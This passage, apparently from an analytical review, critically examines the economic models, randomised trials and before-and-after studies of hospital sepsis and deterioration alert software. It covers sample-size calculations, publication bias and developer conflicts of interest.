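Giglio and colleagues project that BIAlert-Sepsis would bring a net benefit of €3.55 million over five years, a return of 528%. They assume the system saves €1,801 per sepsis patient and multiply this by the number of patients, the share of staff using the system (rising from 60% to 100%) and an accuracy of 85%. They subtract €200,000 for installation and €100,000 a year for maintenance, and discount future amounts by 3% a year.

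The saving per patient is close to the raw difference between the periods, so the projection does not depend on the doubtful 26.1%. The last two multipliers make the projection more cautious, because a difference observed in real use already reflects missed cases and ignored alerts. But the calculation assumes that the software caused the entire difference and that every bed day is worth its full tariff.

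The return depends heavily on those two assumptions. In the base case, the discounted benefits are about €4.2 million and the costs about €0.67 million. If only 20% of the tariff is saved, the five-year net benefit drops from €3.55 million to about €170,000. If the software also accounts for only half of the difference between the periods, the hospital loses about €250,000.

Fewer than 3% of 10,000 simulations with varying inputs showed a loss. The simulations varied the size of the savings but did not test whether the alert caused them. Giglio and colleagues warn that their tariffs give an upper limit, and that the return represents the long-term value of freed capacity, not immediate cash.

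The projected savings do not account for the time staff spend on alerts or the cost of false ones. IdISBa reports that the system correctly ruled out sepsis in 84% of patients without it, a figure from the retrospective study *Hospital-Wide Sepsis Detection*. At Son Llàtzer, which has about 20,000 admissions a year, that would mean false alerts for roughly 3,200 patients. If each took 20 minutes to check, staff would spend about 1,000 hours a year on them. The cost of that time is modest compared with the projected savings at full tariff, but it could matter if the real savings are much smaller. Unnecessary tests and antibiotics would add to the cost.

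Staff of the three organisations that developed the system (the hospital, IdISBa and a Madrid engineering institute) helped write the study. IdISBa announced the results under the headline that the system "reduces ICU admissions by 4%", but the study showed only an association. The fall was 4 percentage points, or about 12% in relative terms.

### Models that assume the benefit

The other estimates combine a model's accuracy with an assumption about how earlier warning affects patients. The assumption usually affects the estimate more than the accuracy does, and it needs support from trials. A 2022 meta-analysis, *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care*, found no evidence that automated sepsis alerts shorten ICU stays, although hospital stays were shorter.

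*Cost and mortality impact of an algorithm-driven sepsis prediction system* (Calvert, Hoffman and colleagues, 2017) estimated that InSight would save 75 lives and $560,000 a year in a 50-bed ICU. The researchers compared how many sepsis cases InSight and older screening tools detected in one hospital's data, then converted the extra detections into lives saved and shorter stays. They valued the days saved at the national average cost. Co-author Ritankar Das founded Dascena, which made InSight.

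However, doctors may already be treating a case that the older tool missed, as they often were at Vanderbilt before the software detected anything. Calvert and colleagues say their method probably underestimates the lives saved, because it considers predictions only up to two hours before sepsis begins. That would be true only if the extra detections led to treatment patients would not otherwise have received. In their abstract, they mention no cost for the software or staff time, although they do report that InSight gives fewer false alarms than the older tools.

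The claimed saving is also small, about $31 per bed per day, so a modest charge for software and staff could cancel it. Preventing 75 deaths would also add costs, because many of the survivors would need further care, as the cost analysis of the HeRO trial suggests.

### NAVOY in Sweden

Ericson, Hjelmgren and colleagues (2022), in *The Potential Cost and Cost-Effectiveness Impact of Using a Machine Learning Algorithm*, modelled the use of NAVOY Sepsis in Swedish ICUs for patients who did not have sepsis on admission. They estimated that it would shorten the average ICU stay by 0.16 days, worth €1,009 per patient, and save 356 lives a year nationally. Giglio and colleagues cite the €1,009 as the saving per ICU admission, but the software costs slightly more than that in the model.

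| | Change in cost per ICU patient with NAVOY |
|---|---|
| Software | +€1,037 |
| ICU days | −€1,009 |
| Ward days | −€134 |
| Readmissions and long-term effects | +€30 |
| Total | −€76 |

The total appears to overstate the software cost, which makes NAVOY look worse. At the assumed price of €90 per ICU day, the software costs €146 per patient. The total includes €1,037 for every patient, but that is the cost per patient who develops sepsis. Using €146, the saving would be about €970.

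The clinical effect is a larger problem. The model assumes that patients whom NAVOY correctly flags start treatment three hours earlier, and that this lowers their risk of septic shock from 56.6% to 40%. Ericson and colleagues chose the 40% "arbitrarily", in their own word. Patients with shock stay in the ICU for 7.4 days in the model and other sepsis patients for 2.0, so preventing shock saves 5.4 days each time. Multiplying the share of patients who develop sepsis by the sensitivity, the fall in risk and the days saved gives:

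0.141 × 0.80 × 0.166 × 5.4 ≈ 0.10 ICU days per patient

Most of the estimated 356 lives saved depend on the same assumption. The model shows no saving if treatment starts less than two hours earlier.

The remaining 0.06 days come from fewer false alarms. The model adds one day in the ICU for every patient wrongly suspected of sepsis, and assumes a specificity of 85.1% for NAVOY and 78.5% for doctors. It at least counts the cost of false alarms, which most economic models ignore. But it treats NAVOY as replacing doctors' judgement, when in practice staff would have the software's false alarms as well as their own. In the randomised trial of NAVOY's accuracy, Sjövall and Persson found a specificity of only 78%, which would remove this part of the benefit.

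When Ericson and colleagues tested a specificity of 78.5%, the saving of €76 became an extra cost of €287 per patient. With the software priced at €146, a saving of about €600 would remain, but without the assumed fall in septic shock there would be almost nothing to offset that price.

The model also uses an average cost of about €6,400 per ICU day, three times the Spanish tariff, so it has the same problem of counting fixed costs as savings. AlgoDx, which makes NAVOY, paid the Swedish Institute for Health Economics to do the analysis. Two of the five authors hold shares in AlgoDx.

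### A Korean model with a borrowed death rate

Lee, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Value of AI in Critical Care Using Real-World Evidence*, asked whether VC-MORS is worth its price. This system, from the Korean company AITRICS, estimates an ICU patient's risk of death in the next six hours. The "real-world evidence" is mainly insurance claims, which supplied the rates of ICU admission and death and the cost of care. It does not measure whether patients with the alert did better.

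The model follows imaginary Korean adults from the age of 19 for the rest of their lives, and switches the system on whenever one of them enters an ICU. VC-MORS correctly flags 55.1% of patients at high risk. The model then multiplies the risk of death for flagged patients by 0.85:

risk of death with AI = 0.551 × 0.85 × usual risk + 0.449 × usual risk ≈ 0.92 × usual risk

The 0.85 comes from research on ICUs with trained intensive care doctors and on remote ICU monitoring by specialists. These doctors can diagnose the problem and change the treatment, while an alert only prompts someone to check the patient. In the model, about 35% of ICU patients in their sixties die, so the assumption implies that VC-MORS saves one in every 35 patients of that age it monitors, a larger benefit than the HeRO trial reported for premature infants.

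With this assumption, the system costs 8.37 million won, or about $6,200, for each quality-adjusted life year gained. A quality-adjusted life year is one year in full health, or an equivalent longer period in poorer health. This cost is well below the Korean threshold of 40 million won, so the system would be good value, though it would slightly increase total spending. The average gain per adult in the model is 0.000074 of a year, or about 39 minutes, because few of them ever enter an ICU.

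Lee and colleagues put the probability that the system is cost-effective at 84%. That figure depends on how uncertain they assumed the borrowed effect to be. The system also stayed below the threshold when they assumed smaller reductions in the risk of death, of 10% and 5%. If the alert has no effect on deaths, however, the hospital pays for it without any benefit to patients. They state that their results are not direct evidence that the system reduces ICU deaths.

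AITRICS supplied the price of 1.2 million won (about $890) per monitored admission, because Korea has no reimbursement fee for such systems yet. The price is meant to include training and routine operation, but the economic model leaves out the cost of the time, tests and treatment that each false alert causes. AITRICS funded the study and three authors are affiliated with the company, although according to the paper, university researchers built and ran the model without company control.

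### Hartford HealthCare: predicting who can go home

Hartford HealthCare, a group of seven hospitals in Connecticut, has reported much larger savings from a different use of prediction. Its models estimate each patient's chances of going home or moving to an ICU in the next 24 and 48 hours, and of dying during the stay. They update once every morning, so they are of little use for detecting sudden deterioration. *Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at Hartford HealthCare* reports that doctors using the tool began discharge paperwork earlier and that the average stay fell by 0.63 days. The hospitals expected to gain between $52 million and $67 million a year.

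An earlier version of the study, *Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at a Large Hospital Network* (2023), gave slightly higher figures of 0.67 days and $55 million to $72 million. It compared 15 medical and cardiology units that used the tool with 12 that did not yet have it, and none of them was an ICU. However, the units that started first may also have been keener to discharge patients promptly.

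The savings reported later are smaller. In Becker's Hospital Review's *How 1 system saved $47M+ with 2 low-cost programs*, Hartford reports a stay that is 0.82 days shorter and about $9.8 million in avoided costs, less than a fifth of the lowest projection. The two amounts may cover different units and periods, but they show that reported savings can differ greatly from projections, even when stays fall by more than expected.

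In *Health system slashes LOS with Epic-linked AI predictive analytics* (Siwicki, 2026), Kombert, a Hartford executive, said that stays across the group had fallen by around 5% since before the tool was introduced. A cut of 0.63 days would be 5% only if patients stayed nearly 13 days on average, so the reduction across the group was probably much smaller than in the study's units. Kombert also credits daily team meetings about discharge, a planned discharge date for each patient, and assigning doctors to particular units. These changes take staff time, and they could shorten stays without any algorithm.

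Hartford also has a commercial interest in the result. It and Dimitris Bertsimas, an MIT mathematician and co-author of the study, created a company, H2O, to sell the technology to other hospitals. Hartford Business Journal's *Hartford HealthCare, MIT professor launch startup aimed at reducing hospital stays* reported that the company planned to enter the market by the end of 2022, before the first version of the study appeared.

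## What separates the studies that found a benefit from those that did not

The table lists the main cases, with the eight randomised trials first. Each change is from the comparison group to the group with the alert, and a dash means no figure is available.

| System and setting | Design | Patients | Alert | Required response | Deaths | Stay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeRO, nine neonatal ICUs | Randomised by patient | 2,989 | Score on a screen | None | 10.2% to 8.1% | No clear change | $768 more per infant, within chance |
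| InSight, two adult ICUs | Randomised by patient | 142 | Phone call to nurse | Bedside check | 21.3% to 9.0% | 2.7 days shorter, within chance | – |
| Vanderbilt sepsis rule, one adult ICU | Randomised by patient | 442 | Page to doctor | A question to answer | 10% to 14%, within chance | No clear change | – |
| Kidney-injury alert, six hospitals | Randomised by patient | 6,030 | Message in the record | None | No fall in death, dialysis or worsening injury combined | – | – |
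| Epic sepsis model, one emergency department | Randomised by patient | 598 | Flag, and message to pharmacist | Pharmacist reviews chart | No clear change | No clear change | – |
| CONCERN, 74 units including 21 ICUs | Randomised by unit | 60,893 stays | Coloured icon | None | 0.95% to 0.55%, first events only | 4% shorter | – |
| Virginia display, one cardiac ward | Randomised by groups of beds | 10,422 visits | Score on a screen | None | No clear change in deaths and emergencies combined | – | – |
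| SCREEN, wards in five hospitals | Wards switched on in random order | 60,055 | Messages to nurses and doctor | Assess and record | 15% lower, only after adjustment | Slightly shorter | – |
| Kaiser Permanente, wards in 19 hospitals | Staggered, mostly not randomised | 43,949 stays | Call from a remote nurse | Bedside assessment | 16% lower | Slightly shorter | – |
| TREWS, five hospitals | Prompt against slow responses | 6,877 | Alert in the record | Agree or disagree | 19% lower | Shorter | – |
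| COMPOSER, two emergency departments | Before-and-after | 6,217 | Message to nurse | Choose one of three answers | 17% below forecast | – | – |
| RWJBarnabas, 11 hospitals | Before-and-after | 23,132 | Message to response team | Unclear | Odds 18% lower | – | – |
| InSight, nine hospitals | Before-and-after | 17,758 | Alert to staff | Unclear | 39.5% lower | 32.3% shorter | $14.5 million a year saved (estimate) |
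| BIAlert-Sepsis, one hospital | Before-and-after | 8,039 | Alert in the record | Unclear | Not measured | ICU stay 0.35 days shorter | 7% lower at tariff prices |

### Study design

All five non-randomised studies that measured deaths reported a fall, compared with four of the eight randomised trials. But the falls in those four trials were not clearly smaller. Two of the three largest relative reductions in the table, 58% for InSight in San Francisco and 36% for CONCERN after adjustment, come from randomised trials.

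Sample size explains more. The reduction in deaths was 58% in a trial of 142 patients, 22% in HeRO with about 3,000, and 15% in SCREEN with 60,000. This fits with how small trials tend to overestimate any effect they find. CONCERN is the exception, with one of the largest samples and one of the largest effects, but it did not count deaths among patients who had another event first.

The effect of study design is easier to see when the systems are similar. Two Korean studies tested software that predicts cardiac arrest on wards. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* compared patients whose alerts staff acted on with the rest, and found a 35% lower risk of death in hospital. The staggered rollout of DeepCARS, a much stronger design, found a 15% lower risk. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General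 Ward Patients* describes a stepped-wedge randomised trial of a similar system, which will show whether the reduction is smaller still.

Estimates for kidney-injury software differ in a similar way. *Effect of clinical decision support systems on clinical outcome* pooled five studies and found 14% lower odds of death (95% confidence interval 1% to 25%). Chen and colleagues' meta-analysis of 12 studies found a 4% lower risk of death, which could be due to chance.

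Five of the studies in the table report reductions in mortality between 15% and 19%, but these figures measure different things. The TREWS figure compares fast responses with slow ones, the COMPOSER figure compares patients' actual outcomes with a forecast, and the RWJBarnabas figure is a change in odds. Their similarity is therefore weak evidence that alerts in general cut deaths by about a sixth.

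Decision-support software usually has modest effects. SPS's *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, an NHS summary of a review of 108 studies with about 1.2 million patients, reports small to moderate improvements in care and small changes in clinical outcomes. A system that cut deaths by a third or more would be very unusual.

### Accuracy

More accurate models have not saved more lives in these studies. Kaiser's model has an AUROC of 0.82 and misses half of the patients who deteriorate, while COMPOSER's AUROC is about 0.94. The reported reductions in deaths are nearly the same, at 16% and 17% respectively. HeRO misses many infections, and SCREEN used three signs that a nurse can check by hand. The kidney alerts were correct almost by definition but had no overall benefit.

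Accurate predictions have also failed to help patients on wards. Mann and colleagues describe a trial by Bailey and colleagues with 19,116 ward patients at one American hospital. The alerts were highly specific for death and ICU transfer, but sending them to the nurse manager did not change the rate of either. *Artificial Intelligence Tool Shows Strong Performance in Predicting Patient Deterioration During Pandemic*, a news item from the US federal health agency AHRQ, describes a tool that remained accurate throughout a randomised trial of more than 10,000 visits. This appears to be the Virginia trial, in which the display made no clear difference to patients.

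Accuracy still matters, since a useless model could help only by making staff more attentive. But above some modest level of accuracy, the other steps between an alert and a saved life probably matter more. The AUROCs are hard to compare because they come from different patients and events. To measure the benefit of extra accuracy, a trial would have to pair two models with the same response. The Thai emergency-department trial came close to this, and the better model gained four minutes for the typical patient.

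### Wards and ICUs

The largest absolute benefits in the table come from ICUs, although alerts should give ward staff more new information than they give ICU staff. Per 1,000 patients, the published results imply 21 lives saved with HeRO and 124 with InSight, compared with about 5 with SCREEN, 4 with CONCERN and 3 at Kaiser. InSight's figure is too large to be credible. HeRO's could be credible because sepsis is hard to spot in premature infants.

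Alerts also have more deaths to prevent in the ICU because baseline risk is higher. If 3% of ward patients die and an alert prevents 15% of those deaths, it saves 4.5 lives per 1,000 patients. In an ICU where 15% die, an alert has to prevent only 3% of deaths to save as many. ICU alerts could therefore be worth having even if they gave staff much less information, though an effect that small would be extremely hard to detect.

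There is too little ICU evidence to test the explanation. Among adult ICU trials, only the San Francisco one reported fewer deaths. Publishing separate results for CONCERN's 21 ICUs could add much more evidence. In children's intensive care, *Incidence of cardiac arrest following implementation of a predictive analytics display* compared cardiac arrests before and after a 24-bed unit in Virginia began showing staff a risk display. Arrests fell, but this could be due to chance.

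### What the alert was compared with

Of the two adult ICU trials in the table, the Vanderbilt trial compared its alert with no alert and found no benefit, while the InSight trial compared its alert with a sepsis detector already in use and reported the largest benefit of all. An alert should add most where there was none before, so this pattern is one more reason to doubt the InSight result, unless the older detector was nearly useless.

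"Usual care" varies widely between trials. Yin and colleagues counted any monitoring that both groups in a trial received as standard care, which could be a nurse taking vital signs or an existing early-warning score. In practice, the most important comparator is the staff. At Vanderbilt, doctors had often started treatment before the software detected anything, so it was hard to show a benefit even against no alert.

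### Does an alert work only if staff have to respond?

People who install these systems often say that an alert works only when someone has to act on it. Kaiser's programme, in which nurses check each alert, fits this claim, as does SCREEN, in which the message reappeared until the doctor answered.

HeRO and CONCERN do not fit this pattern, because both trials reported fewer deaths with passive displays that required no response. HeRO's staff were trained in how to respond to a rising score but were not obliged to. The Virginia display was also passive and produced no measurable change, so passive displays don't reliably help.

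Hospitals that required staff to respond to alerts also made other changes. Kaiser's hospitals, for example, had dedicated rapid-response nurses, so any fall in deaths may have come from having those nurses rather than from requiring them to respond.

Requiring staff to respond to alerts can add more where they respond less often already. Doctors in the Vanderbilt trial responded to 84% of first alerts, so requiring a response to every one would have added only 16 responses per 100 alerts. The main problem there was that staff had nothing new to do in response. Semler's team gave ICU doctors a tool with treatment advice, but the doctors used it to enter orders in only 28% of the cases where they could have. Requiring a response there could have made a much larger difference, if the advice was useful.

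*Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems* (Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues, 2013) examined 162 randomised trials from all of medicine to find what successful systems had in common. Systems that made clinicians give a reason for overriding the advice succeeded more often, which supports requiring a response. Systems that put the advice inside the electronic chart or ordering screen succeeded less often, although CONCERN's icon sits in the chart. These comparisons are between trials, so systems with and without a feature may also differ in other ways.

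None of the trials in the table randomised whether staff had to respond to alerts. A direct test would give every unit the same alert and vary only that requirement. The claim that alerts need a mandatory response is therefore plausible but unproven, and it does not hold as a general rule, because HeRO and CONCERN found a benefit without one.

### How large a trial would have to be

Suppose that 15% of patients in an ICU die and an alert lowers this to 13%. That would be an excellent result, with one life saved for every 50 patients monitored. For an 80% chance of detecting it with the usual two-sided test, a trial that randomises individual patients needs, in each group:

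(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.13 × 0.87) / 0.02² ≈ 4,700 patients

That makes about 9,400 in total. A trial that randomises whole ICUs needs more patients, because outcomes within an ICU are correlated. With 500 patients per ICU and a correlation of 0.005, it needs about 3.5 times as many (1 + 499 × 0.005).

| Correlation within an ICU | Patients needed | ICUs needed, at 500 patients each |
|---|---|---|
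| Patients randomised individually | 9,400 | – |
| 0.001 | 14,200 | 28 |
| 0.005 | 33,000 | 66 |
| 0.01 | 56,600 | 113 |

Running the trial for longer in the same ICUs adds limited information, because each ICU can contribute at most the equivalent of 1 / 0.005 = 200 independent patients. At that correlation, a trial needs at least 47 ICUs, however many patients each one treats, and CONCERN had 21.

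The adult ICU trials were far smaller than this. InSight had 142 patients, the NAVOY trial 305, Semler's trial 407 and the Vanderbilt trial 442, which add up to 1,296, or about a seventh of the 9,400. A trial the size of InSight would have about a 6% chance of detecting a fall from 15% to 13%, and one the size of the Vanderbilt trial about a 9% chance. A single trial with all 1,296 patients would have only an 18% chance. The trials' failure to find a benefit of this size is therefore almost no evidence against one.

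The HeRO trial was large enough to be informative but too small to reliably detect an effect of the size it found. If the display really lowers deaths from 10.2% to 8.1%, a repeat of the trial would reach significance only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% would require about 6,000 infants.

The required size rises quickly as the effect gets smaller.

| ICU mortality without and with the alert | Randomised by patient | Randomised by ICU (correlation 0.005) |
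|---|---|---|
| 15% and 12% | 4,100 | 14,200 |
| 15% and 13% | 9,400 | 33,000 |
| 15% and 14% | 38,900 | 136,000 |

Even a trial that randomised patients individually would need about 195,000 of them to detect a 3% relative reduction in deaths, enough to save as many lives per 1,000 patients as a good ward alert.

A crossover trial, which switches each ICU between alerts and ordinary care, can be much smaller. Khanna and colleagues used this design in two wards. The multiplier becomes 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ − *m* × η, where *m* is the number of patients per ICU in each period, ρ is the correlation within a period and η is the correlation between periods. With 250 patients per period, ρ at 0.005 and η at 0.004, the multiplier is about 1.25, and the trial needs about 11,800 patients in 24 ICUs. The value of η is an assumption, and staff may keep using what they learned from the alerts after the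 alerts are switched off. But a group of hospitals that share a records system could run a trial of this size, and SCREEN and CONCERN both enrolled far more patients.

### Missing studies and developers who test their own systems

Studies with disappointing results may go unpublished. *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning* found so few reports of poorly performing algorithms that it concluded publication bias was highly probable. This finding concerns accuracy on old records, where researchers can easily drop an unsuccessful model without publishing the results.

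The evidence is thinner for effects on patients. The pooled analysis of five studies of kidney-injury software used Egger's test, which checks whether smaller studies report larger effects. It showed signs of bias for length of stay but not for deaths (p = 0.28), though with only five studies the test could easily miss a real bias. Yin and colleagues had too few trials for a formal test. They found no completed eligible trial that had gone unpublished, but they were concerned that pilot trials had reported patient outcomes selectively, and they could not confirm or rule out publication bias.

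Small trials are the most likely to go unpublished, and the adult ICU evidence is fragile enough that one missing trial could matter. Together, the San Francisco and Vanderbilt trials had about 37 deaths among 287 patients with alerts (12.9%) and 38 among 297 without (12.8%). The two alerts differed, so these combined figures are not a good estimate of either one's effect, but they show that one ordinary-sized trial with the opposite result is enough to cancel the most striking finding in the field. If 20 teams each ran a small trial of a useless alert and used a one-tailed test, as the InSight trial did, about one of them would report a statistically significant benefit.

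Before-and-after studies are even easier to publish selectively, because a hospital can look at its results before deciding to write a paper. Suppose 300 hospitals install a sepsis alert that has no effect, and each compares 1,000 sepsis patients before with 1,000 after, with an average mortality of 10%. By chance alone, about five hospitals would see mortality fall by at least a quarter, and they would have the best reason to publish. Such selection could account for much of the difference between the randomised and non-randomised results.

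Developers also evaluate most systems themselves. Roshanov and colleagues found the same for decision support in general, and found that developers' evaluations were more likely to show a benefit than outsiders' evaluations. In the table, eight of the studies that measured deaths involved the system's developers or maker, and seven of those reported fewer deaths. The exception is the Virginia trial, for which DecenTrialz's *Predictive Monitoring*, a copy of the registry entry, lists the display's maker as a collaborating sponsor. Of the five studies that tested a standard rule or software bought from Epic, two reported fewer deaths. With only 13 studies, this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2 by Fisher's exact test).

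Developers may also get better results because they know the system well and train staff carefully. In that case the benefit is real but may be smaller at hospitals that simply buy the software. Comparing published trials cannot show whether the better results come from good implementation or favourable analysis.

Favourable analyses of a trial can appear long after it ends. *The principles of whole-hospital predictive analytics monitoring for clinical medicine*, by HeRO's developers, lists a shorter stay among the trial's benefits, although infants with the display spent about a day longer in intensive care on average. A later analysis of the trial's data found that 83.6% of infants with the display had gone home alive before day 120, compared with 80.1% of the others. The difference in deaths accounts for more than half of that 3.5-point gap.

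Publication bias cannot explain the results of HeRO, CONCERN or SCREEN as it might explain those of a small trial, because all three ran for a year or more at several hospitals and a null result would have been hard to hide. The doubts about them concern chance, adjustment and the choice of outcome, which a search for missing trials will not settle. A published benefit can also be too large even when no one has a commercial interest in it. No company had a stake in CONCERN, but its reported 11.2% cut in length of stay became 4% after a correction.
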